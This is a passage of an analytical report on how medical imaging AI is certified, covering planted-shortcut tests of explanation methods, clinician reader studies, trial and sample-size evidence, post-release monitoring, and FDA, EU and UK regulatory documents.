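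On images without the tag, the faulty and normal networks' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The group concludes that such maps would not alert anyone to an unknown cue. This is probably right, but the numbers are hard to interpret. A similarity of 0.37 is weak on the group's scale, so the maps did differ. That difference is informative only if it is larger than the usual difference between the maps of two normal networks trained from different starting weights.

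When the group supplied example images of each fault, concept activation detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. The group then looked only at concepts a radiologist would choose, six parts of the hand such as the wrist and the finger joints, and found no statistically significant difference in their scores between faulty and normal networks. A developer who reported only these clinical concepts could therefore show reassuring results for a network that relies on the tag.

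Some software looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. In the group's test, it put the tag in its own segment in only 25% of examples, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

Training-image ranking revealed the planted fault if the reviewer started from an image that contained the cue. However, a common quality measure for such rankings would lead a reviewer to prefer the faulty networks. It counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the new image, and this count was higher for the faulty networks. This makes sense, because a cue that marks one class also makes the images of that class more similar to one another.

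### Asking people for a verdict

The group also recruited 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Some participants received an explicit warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. They saw the classifier's predictions, either alone or with one of the three kinds of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for deployment. These are the median ratings:

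| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group of participants rejected the faulty classifier without a warning. When participants were warned, only the group that saw concept activation scores rejected it, with a median response of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know what to look for.

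The medians are slightly more encouraging. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or concept scores rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. But a median of 3 is neutral, and a reviewer who is neutral about a faulty classifier has not caught the fault. One-point differences may also be partly noise, since participants who received a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty classifier.

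The participants judged pictures of dogs, and the study did not recruit physicians. A radiologist would know that a hospital tag has nothing to do with the age of a hand, and might find it more suspicious than a layperson would. But almost anyone can see that a tag is irrelevant to a dog's breed, so the task was easy in that respect. A detection rate also can't be calculated directly from the ratings, because the participants never had to say whether the classifier was faulty.

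### The information that people overlook

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied that explanations may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people fail to notice it. They replaced the human inspector with a second network that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty classifier.

For each planted cue, the researchers trained 100 faulty and 100 clean classifiers. They trained the inspecting network on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The divergence score is the inspecting network's accuracy on the test classifiers, so 0.5 means it did no better than guessing. Every type of explanation gets this score, so the types can be compared directly.

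The group argued that the earlier similarity measures don't allow such comparisons. They constructed an ideal heatmap, which always highlights the shortcut when it should, and another made of random noise. On known-signal detection, one of the earlier measures, the ideal heatmap scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. The group's own score separated the two clearly, at 0.823 and 0.512. This is a strong reason not to read much into any single similarity value. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images, so the result evidently depends on how a group generates and scales its maps.

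The table gives the divergence scores for classifiers trained on simple shapes. The last column covers only images that lacked the cue and came from the class the cue had marked in training.

| Planted cue | Explanation | All images | Images without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner square | Heatmap | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Corner square | Training-image ranking | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Noise over the whole image | Heatmap | 0.72 | 0.86 |
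| Noise over the whole image | Training-image ranking | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The last column has the most surprising result. A human would see nothing wrong in a heatmap of an image with no square, yet the inspecting network could usually detect from it that the classifier relied on squares. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about shortcuts, though frequently in a form people can't perceive.

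This probably doesn't count as detecting an *unknown* shortcut. The inspecting network had learned from 140 classifiers, half of which had exactly the fault it had to detect. A reviewer who could train 70 classifiers to rely on a corner square must already suspect that shortcut. The experiment would be much more relevant to certification if the network had learned from classifiers that relied on squares and then detected ones that relied on stripes. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

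### Shortcuts that are invisible in the image

Some cues, such as whatever reveals a patient's sex in a brain scan, have no visible form that an inspector could recognise. OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues introduced in December 2025, tests for such cues by comparing three networks: the classifier under review, a network that predicts the patient's sex, and a reference classifier trained for the same diagnosis on data in which that diagnosis is equally common in both sexes.

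The software makes heatmaps from all three networks, divides each map into regions and ranks the regions by their average heat. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network. Next, it uses the reference's ranking to predict the other two and keeps only the differences between actual and predicted ranks, *e*. The result is a partial correlation:

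ρ = corr(*e* of the reviewed classifier, *e* of the sex predictor)

If the reviewed classifier and the sex predictor both rank the area of the breast shadow much higher than the reference's ranking would predict, that area increases ρ. A high ρ suggests that the classifier relies on areas that contain information about sex more heavily than the diagnosis requires.

To test this, Achara and colleagues trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs. In the most skewed training set, 4,975 of 5,000 radiographs of women showed fluid, compared with 25 of 5,000 radiographs of men. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 for another. It fell towards zero as the researchers balanced the training data.

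A linear probe could not make this distinction. It recovered the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.924 from the most skewed classifier and 0.909 from the balanced one, although the two classifiers differed sharply in accuracy for the worst-served group of patients.

Averaging over a dataset can hide a cue that affects only some patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping a separate comparison for each image and grouping images with similar patterns. It uses the error rate in each group to rank new images by risk. In tests on faces, birds, chest radiographs, lymph-node slides and skin lesions, the fifth of images ranked riskiest contained well over a fifth of the errors. A reviewer could use this ranking to decide which images to examine first.

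On chest radiographs, the shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow and other areas outside the lungs, as hoped. But covering the shortcut regions often barely changed accuracy and had inconsistent effects on the gap between the best- and worst-served groups. On the lymph-node slides, the gap widened. The maps may have missed part of the shortcut, or the shortcut and the tumour may occupy the same pixels.

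The reference network can also be faulty, and a shortcut it shares with the tested network is hard to find by comparing the two. For the lymph-node slides, one of the reviewed designs had a gap of 40 percentage points between its best- and worst-served groups, and its supposedly balanced reference still had a gap of 28 points.

Both methods work with cues that nobody can see, but the reviewer still has to name the attribute that the cue reveals, such as sex or hospital. A reviewer who has those labels can also compare the classifier's accuracy between groups directly. On the chest radiographs, the direct comparison showed a gap of 41 points for one reviewed design and 12 for its reference, without any maps. The maps add a location, which can help to explain the fault. The methods in this section require the following:

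| Method | What the reviewer needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | Images that contain the cue, and the class it favours |
| Concept activation | A named cue and example images of it |
| Training-image ranking | The training data and a new image with the cue |
| Explainer Divergence Scores | Many faulty and clean classifiers for the same cue |
| OSCAR and its successor | A named attribute, labels for it, a balanced reference and an attribute predictor |

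### Clinicians with a biased model

Developers sometimes argue that a hidden fault matters less if doctors see an explanation with each diagnosis, because they can overrule the classifier when its reasons look wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, which the University of Michigan describes in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

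The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. They assessed the first two cases without AI and the next six with a model's predictions, which were systematically biased in three of the six. The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see image-based explanations as well.

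Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the model's predictions moved that figure.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (the table's figures are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even the top of that range would leave clinicians doing worse than with no AI. The problem was visible in the explanations, which the University of Michigan reports highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

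These clinicians diagnosed patients one at a time and saw only three biased predictions each, whereas a reviewer can look through hundreds of heatmaps for a pattern. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on doctors to catch a fault after approval, but weaker evidence about what a dedicated inspection would find.

Later reader studies are mostly small. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. The median study had ten clinicians and the largest had 118. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because they were small.

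Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it, trust in 24 of 33, and diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34. The figure for diagnostic decisions partly reflects the benefit of the AI itself rather than its explanations. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. When another group deployed a model with Grad-CAM heatmaps in a working emergency department, the 45 physicians there did not change their diagnoses.

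Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from following a model that is wrong, and two of them found an improvement. Both used explanations designed to slow readers down or to present opposing arguments. In a third study, clinicians followed 86% of the deliberately wrong predictions. In a fourth, more detailed explanations reduced accuracy. In a fifth, explanations made clinicians more confident both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

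The findings on trust are therefore ambiguous. An explanation should lower trust in a faulty classifier, and one that raises trust in every classifier does not help tell faulty classifiers from sound ones. Yet when Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 46 radiologists and residents in *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, the most common reason for wanting explanations was to have confidence and trust in the model. Another frequent reason was to understand and validate the features behind its output. The survey did not test what respondents could do with explanations.

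### What a clean inspection leaves

A reviewer can combine the two error rates with a prior, the probability before inspection that the classifier has a serious shortcut. No one knows this probability for medical classifiers in general, so suppose it is 30%. Suppose also that inspection detects 60% of serious shortcuts and raises a false alarm for 20% of sound classifiers.

Out of 1,000 classifiers, 300 then have a serious shortcut. The inspection flags 180 of these and passes 120. It also passes 560 of the 700 sound ones. The share of faulty classifiers among all that pass is 120/680, or about 18%. In general, with a prior π, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

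remaining risk = π(1 − *d*) / [π(1 − *d*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]

A clean inspection therefore lowers the risk of a serious fault from 30% to 18%, which few hospitals would accept. A flag raises it to 56%, since 180 of the 320 flagged classifiers are faulty. The next table keeps the false-alarm rate at 20% and varies the other two figures.

| Detection rate | Prior of 10% | Prior of 30% | Prior of 50% |
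|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 9.7% | 20.0% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 98% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

Reducing false alarms helps much less than improving detection. If the prior probability of a fault is 30% and inspection detects 60% of faults, eliminating false alarms would lower the remaining risk only from 18% to 15%.

To reduce the remaining risk from a prior of 30% to 1%, the inspection must miss no more than 1.9% of serious shortcuts. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3/0.019, or roughly 160 planted faults with none missed. If one is missed, the test needs about 250. It must also include sound classifiers, mixed in at random, so that the inspectors can't succeed by flagging everything.

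If several weaker inspections each had the 60% and 20% rates above and failed independently, every clean result would halve the odds of a fault, and six clean results would bring the risk below 1%. But at least one of the six would raise a false alarm for 74% of sound classifiers. The inspections are also unlikely to fail independently. In the hand radiographs, all four heatmap methods missed the blur, so a reviewer who ran all four would have learned little more about it than from running one.

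### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The bound from a planted-fault test covers only faults like the ones planted. If all 160 planted faults are hospital tags, the bound doesn't apply to faults involving blur. To cover more kinds of fault, a developer would have to vary the cue, its position, its strength and the share of patients who have it. Even then, the sample would include only faults that somebody thought to plant.

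Planted faults tend to be stronger than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues put their tag on every image of one class and kept only networks with a spurious score above 0.85. The melanoma classifier that reacted to violet pen marks classified 91 of the 130 unmarked lesions as benign, and adding the ink increased the number it called melanoma by 42. If the ink changed no lesion from melanoma to benign, the classifier's spurious score is 42/91, or 0.46. The test would therefore have excluded an approved device with a well-documented shortcut, because it would have counted as neither faulty nor normal.

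Natural cues can also be real indicators of illness, as with the word PORTABLE, which goes with sicker patients. An inspector may find it easier to reject a cue that has no connection to illness, such as an MGH tag that a researcher pastes onto images of children's hands. A real classifier may also use several weak shortcuts, so removing or highlighting any one of them has only a small effect.

A more realistic way to plant a fault is to leave the images unaltered and choose which patients go into the training set. Zech and colleagues did this by varying how pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals, and Achara and colleagues did it with patients' sex in both of their methods. The cue is then natural, with its usual subtlety, and only its link to the diagnosis is artificial. However, researchers can do this only for attributes that someone has recorded.

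Researchers can also test inspection on the errors that real classifiers make instead of on planted faults. Chapagai and colleagues did this at three sites, and their heatmap measure added almost nothing beyond the classifier's own confidence. Such tests avoid artificial cues, but researchers can't tell from an error on one patient whether a shortcut caused it.

Detection rates from planted faults are probably optimistic, because the planted cues are strong, distinct and often easy to see. Specialists might detect more faults than the lay participants in the dog-breed study did, but no experiment described here measured how often radiologists or dermatologists find a classifier's fault without knowing beforehand what it is. The 60% in the calculation above is therefore only an assumption, and a developer who claims a higher rate should have to demonstrate it.

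## Certifying by measured performance, and what regulators ask for

Since nobody knows how often inspection catches a real fault, a reviewer might prefer to judge the classifier by its errors instead of inspecting its features. The developer would test it at hospitals that supplied no training data, count its errors separately for different groups of patients, compare care with and without it in a prospective trial, and keep measuring its performance after release. Each step requires patients and time, which limits what can be certified.

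### How many patients a test needs

Suppose a developer expects a classifier to catch 90% of breast cancers and wants to measure its sensitivity to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If *p* is the sensitivity and *n* the number of independent cancers in the test, the margin of error is about

*d* = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1/0.03², or about 384 cancers. Only women with cancer count towards sensitivity, so if 0.6% of screening examinations come from them, the developer needs 384/0.006 = 64,000 examinations.

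| Margin of error | Cancers needed | Screening examinations |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 138 | 23,000 |
| ±3 points | 384 | 64,000 |
| ±1 point | 3,457 | 576,000 |

Developers can save most of this effort by collecting known cancers from hospital archives. But an archive contains only the cancers that somebody found, so the classifier may score better on it than it would in practice. Archived images can also contain traces of treatment, such as the chest tubes in the NIH images of collapsed lungs.

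An overall figure can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. If a classifier catches 92% of cancers in one group and 52% in another, and the second group has 5% of all cancers, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. A test with 384 cancers would include only about 19 from the second group. If the classifier caught 10 of those 19, the result would suggest a problem, but the sensitivity estimate would have a margin of error of about 22 points. Measuring sensitivity in this group to within 3 points would take more than a thousand cancers from the group.

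In its 2025 draft guidance for developers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends reporting results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, among other factors. Developers need enough patients for a statistical test in a subgroup only if they make a specific claim about it. Otherwise the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers", so a submission could easily include an inconclusive subgroup result like the 10 out of 19.

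The number of hospitals matters as much as the number of patients, because a classifier can lose nearly all its sensitivity to a finding at a new hospital, as the DenseNet did with edema at Stanford. FDA generally considers a single site inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If a classifier works at three hospitals chosen at random, it could still fail at up to 63% of all hospitals (with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05). The developer would need 59 hospitals without a failure to bring that bound below 5%. Adding patients at the same three hospitals doesn't lower the bound.

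### A randomised trial in breast screening

A trial can measure what happens to patients when doctors use the software. Sweden's MASAI trial is one of the largest in medical imaging. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find but doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

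| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening. The group decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly excluded an unacceptable increase but did not show that AI lowers the rate.

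The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. The published rates imply that screening with AI found about 340 cancers and missed 82, while screening without it found about 260 and missed 93. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of tumours in both groups, yet screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers and left only about 11 fewer to appear later. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within the follow-up period. Finding them early may have helped some of these women, but others may have had tumours that would never have harmed them.

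This is still much stronger evidence for a certificate than plausible heatmaps, because it directly compares two ways of screening and includes the radiologists' responses to the software. The FDA likewise usually relies mainly on reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without a device, to evaluate software that helps them read images.

The evidence applies to this software, used in this way, in Swedish screening. It doesn't show how well the software would do without a radiologist. The FDA also warns that AI devices may be unusually sensitive to quirks in their data and may need a higher share of US patients in their tests, so a US developer could not submit a Swedish result alone. More than three years passed between the last woman's enrolment and publication. If the developer has retrained the network since then, the trial measured a different network from the one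 on sale.

### Searching for patients the classifier fails

Subgroup analysis works only for groups that somebody thought to record. Slice discovery automatically searches for groups of similar images on which the classifier makes many errors. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends the method from images to radiology reports and metadata, the information a scanner stores with an image. Its software doesn't need access to the classifier's weights or training data.

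The software starts with a set of labelled test images and runs the classifier on them. A separate model, BioMedCLIP, converts each image, its report and its metadata into vectors, which the software joins into one vector *u*. It then sorts the patients into clusters, called slices, by maximising

*L* = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S*ⱼ) P(*u*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) [P(*y*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ) P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S*ⱼ)]^γ

Here *S*ⱼ is a slice, *y*ᵢ is a patient's true label and *ŷ*ᵢ is the classifier's answer. A slice scores well if its patients have similar vectors and share a label and an answer, such as the label "pneumothorax" and the answer "no pneumothorax". Raising γ gives more weight to the labels and answers. The group set γ to 10.

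To explain a slice, the software compares the slice's reports with those of patients in the same class whom the classifier labeled correctly. It scores how distinctive each word is in each set, then subtracts the average for the correct answers from the average for the errors. If "tube" averages 0.30 among the errors and 0.05 among the correct answers, its score is 0.25, and a reviewer would look at patients with tubes.

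Liu and colleagues tested this on three planted faults in chest radiographs. In the first, medical devices such as tubes appeared mostly in training images without a collapsed lung, so the classifier learned to treat a device as evidence against a collapsed lung. In the second, very few of the training images of enlarged hearts were side views. In the third, they reversed 30% of the positive labels on frontal images for a classifier that detects any abnormal finding. They trained 100 classifiers for each fault, using 1,000 radiographs to train each one and 300 to test it.

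The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a slice that had the planted attribute. The baseline is the share among all the classifier's errors, without any search.

| Information used | Devices | Side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
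| Baseline | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The best result, 0.91, is less impressive than it looks because the metadata include the view, so anyone who counted errors by view would have found this fault. The search improved only moderately on the baseline for the device fault, which is the most like a real shortcut, although the distinctive words did include "tube" and "line". With wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations tested beat the baseline.

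Real audits would probably do worse. The software produced up to five slices per classifier, and the group reported the one with the highest precision, which they could identify only because they knew the planted fault. A reviewer would have to investigate all five. The group also discarded classifiers whose accuracy differed by less than 10 points between patients with and without the attribute, and made sure that 20% of each test set came from the failing group. If a cue affected 1% of patients, a test set of 300 would contain about three of them. (Bhatia is also a founder and director of the company that trades as Aival.)

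Slice discovery can still reveal a fault that nobody suspected, without requiring a radiologist to name any units. But it can only find faults that cause errors in the test set. If the test hospitals all use the same marker, it can't find the patients whom the classifier would miss at other hospitals.

### Measuring again after release

Hospitals replace scanners, and their mix of patients changes. The FDA therefore advises developers to watch for changes in the input images, the patients and the users, as well as in the error rate. It acknowledges that testing before release may not completely control the risks from such changes.

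Monitoring a classifier's errors can be a slow way to detect a problem. Suppose a screening programme performs 20,000 examinations a year, and 120 of them (0.6%) are of women with cancer. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% would miss about 12 of the cancers. If a new scanner reduced the sensitivity to 80%, it would miss about 24. An alarm set at 19 misses would detect this drop about nine times out of ten, with roughly a 3% chance of a false alarm in a normal year. But many of the missed cancers would not become known until the women developed symptoms, which could take up to two years. A check on the images could detect the new scanner on its first day, although it couldn't show whether the change affected any diagnosis.

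### Whether a reviewer needs to know why it works

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended certification by performance in a 2019 article in the *Hastings Center Report*. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam came to a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, mainly because of the weaknesses of explanation methods. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

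- A certificate promises a limited rate of error in an intended use.
- A good study measures that rate, whether or not anyone knows how the device works.
- Medicine already relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown.
- Current explanations of a network's diagnoses are too unreliable to add much assurance.
- So a certificate should depend on validation, and explanation should not be a condition of approval.

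Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder. A convincing mechanism can also be misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but a randomised trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths. A reviewer who approves a classifier because its heatmap highlights the lungs is relying on similar reasoning.

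There is also good evidence that explanations are unreliable. At three sites, heatmaps added almost nothing beyond the classifier's own confidence, and showing clinicians explanations did not reliably protect them from a biased model. But Ghassemi and colleagues mostly criticize explanations of individual diagnoses. They accept that the same tools can help developers and auditors find faults in a model as a whole, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

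The premise about measurement is the most vulnerable, because a study measures the error rate only under the conditions it sampled. A larger test of Zech and colleagues' most skewed pneumonia classifier at the training hospitals would have measured its good performance there more precisely, but would not have revealed its failure in Indiana.

Drugs have this problem too, since patients in trials are often younger or healthier than those who later take the drug. But a tablet has the same ingredients at every hospital, while the input to a classifier changes with the scanner, the technician and the file format. Knowing the mechanism helps in both cases. Pharmacologists who know which liver enzyme breaks down a drug can predict dangerous combinations that no trial included. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a classifier relies on a metal marker can predict that it will fail at a hospital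 that doesn't use one, before it misses any diagnoses there.

Supporters of validation can reasonably reply that the prediction about the marker can be tested by erasing the marker and counting the errors, and that the error count is what justifies refusing the certificate. An incomplete account of the mechanism could also do harm if it led a reviewer to test at fewer hospitals. Rudin would avoid the choice by requiring models whose reasoning is visible from the start, though an image classifier's named concepts need testing too.

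Both sides can accept that a suspicious feature is a reason to run another test. They disagree about whether a reassuring inspection can replace some of the testing, and the experiments with planted faults give little support for that. But no test can cover a scanner that doesn't exist yet, so a developer has to either argue from some understanding of what the classifier uses or restrict the certificate to the equipment tested.

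### What FDA asks for

Like the critics of pure validation, FDA warns in its draft guidance that a model can learn shortcuts from the study data, and that these are hard to identify when humans can't understand the variables the model uses. But it responds by stressing the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data. It does not recommend examining what the network's units have learned.

FDA recommends that the developer describe how they built the model, including the architecture, the "features", how they selected those features, and the loss function, in enough detail for a competent specialist to build an equivalent model. For a table of patient data, the features would be columns such as age and blood pressure. For a network that learns its features from pixels, a developer could probably comply by describing the images, the layers and the training, without naming any learned features.

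The recommendations on testing are much more specific. Developers should set the criteria for success in advance, keep the test data away from the people who build the model, and test how the model handles foreseeable changes in the input where the risk justifies it. FDA mentions rotation, changes in light and random noise as possible problems for image classifiers, particularly skin-lesion apps that use an ordinary phone camera. DeGrave and colleagues' colour test is one such check.

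The FDA treats explanations mainly as part of the user interface. It says they can increase confidence in a model's output but "could also significantly mislead users", and it recommends that developers test the explanations. A developer who submits heatmaps may therefore have to provide evidence about the heatmaps as well as the classifier.

None of this is binding, and FDA still listed the document as a draft in mid-2026. The requirements also depend on the route to market. In the 510(k) route, a developer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may be a device without AI. FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for this route. It may require one for a new type of device, or make one a condition of approval for the highest-risk devices.

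An inspection of a network would not apply to a retrained version, which may have new features as well as new error rates. Developers can ask for permission to make updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that the plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will validate them and what effects they may have.

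The agency had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices under these rules by April 2026, according to a BioSpace article that the research company ICON wrote and paid for. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide from a consultancy, supports that figure with a count of the official list, which had 1,524 entries in late March and 1,614 after the update of 4 September. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a study of 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, of which 76% were in radiology.

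These figures are incomplete. FDA says on the list's web page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it finds most entries by searching public documents for AI-related terms. Every listed device has met the requirements for its route to market. But the public summaries leave out most of what a developer may submit, so a hospital can't tell from them whether FDA saw any evidence about learned features.

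A listing also doesn't mean that a device has been through a trial like MASAI. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices that found reported data from a randomised trial for only 1.6% of them and reported patient health outcomes for fewer than 1%. Some developers may have submitted evidence that the public summaries omit. Even so, the case for relying on measured performance depends on good measurements, and few have been published for many authorised devices.

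### Software that writes its answers

FDA is now considering how to test generative devices, which produce text or images instead of choosing from a fixed list of diagnoses. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. FDA stresses on the paper's web page that the paper is neither guidance nor a statement of the evidence the agency expects in future submissions.

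The proposed approach resembles how medical schools and hospitals assess doctors. The FDA describes two stages before release: benchmarking outside the clinic, and "clinical confirmation" that the device performs as intended. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), benchmarking would cover clinical knowledge, safety, communication and how well the device generalises. Clinical confirmation could range from a test on old patient records to a randomised trial, depending on the risk. A hospital might also run the device in the background without acting on its output.

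Developers can't test every question a user might ask such a device. FDA is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards is stronger, for example by repeating the benchmarks or having clinicians review samples of real outputs. A device maker may also know little about how someone else trained the general-purpose model underlying its device, so FDA is considering a confidential file in which that model's developer could describe it. Mondaq gives the example of model cards, which summarise a model's characteristics and performance but would not normally show what individual units detect.

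### European and British rules

In the European Union, a diagnostic classifier normally needs a certificate under the Medical Device Regulation. A notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority, assesses the developer's evidence. The regulation requires software to perform reliably and repeatably in its intended use. The developer must support this with a clinical evaluation, manage the risks and collect data after release. The regulation does not specifically require the developer to identify a network's learned features.

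The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, a class that includes many AI-enabled medical devices. Developers must make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The people who oversee the system must be able to notice when it goes wrong and to disregard or override its output, and they must be aware that people tend to trust machines too much.

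The Act's rules on technical documentation come closest to requiring feature-level evidence. Developers must describe the system's general logic and the relevance of its different parameters. They might use feature analysis to help meet this duty, but the Act doesn't prescribe a method or a minimum reliability for the analysis. The documentation could include a concept score with no known detection rate without violating any explicit standard.

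The high-risk duties do not yet apply. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own European safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in full.

Britain is still designing its new system. On 10 September 2026, the government published the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). The commission advises the government, so its report imposes no duties on developers. The report's main criticism of current rules, as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, is that they suit static products better than software that changes quickly and performs differently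 from place to place.

Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that all 44 recommendations have since been accepted. The commission favours monitoring throughout a product's life, evidence of performance in diverse populations, and model cards or regularly updated labels for users. It also wants some products to enter use in stages while developers collect more evidence. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a full timetable in spring 2027.

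The documents differ most in what they want developers to tell users:

| Document | Evidence about learned features | Information for users | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Design description, no test of learned features | Labelling, with testing of any explanations | Independent tests, subgroups and several sites |
| FDA discussion paper | Not among the proposed stages | Communication skills as part of benchmarking | Benchmarks, clinical confirmation and monitoring |
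| EU Medical Device Regulation | No specific requirement | Instructions for use | Clinical evaluation and follow-up |
| EU AI Act | General logic and relevance of parameters | Enough to interpret and override outputs | Accuracy and robustness |
| UK commission | None in Mills & Reeve's summary | Model cards and updated labels | Diverse populations and monitoring |

### One recent certificate

A hospital may see little of the evidence behind a device's certificate. In November 2026, for example, a2z Radiology AI announced that the notified body Scarlet had certified its software, a2z-Drafter, under the Medical Device Regulation. The software reads CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis in adults, flags urgent cases and supplies findings for a draft report. It covers 182 findings, from bleeding around the brain to kidney stones. It is certified as Class IIb, the second-highest of the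 regulation's four risk classes.

All of these details come from the company's press release. A hospital could ask Scarlet to confirm the certificate, its scope and its class, but the company's other statements need more evidence. Its co-founder Pranav Rajpurkar says the company evaluated each finding separately against criteria set in advance. This would be good practice, and this kind of claim matters most for a certificate based on performance. But the announcement gives no sensitivity, specificity, number of patients or number of hospitals for any finding.

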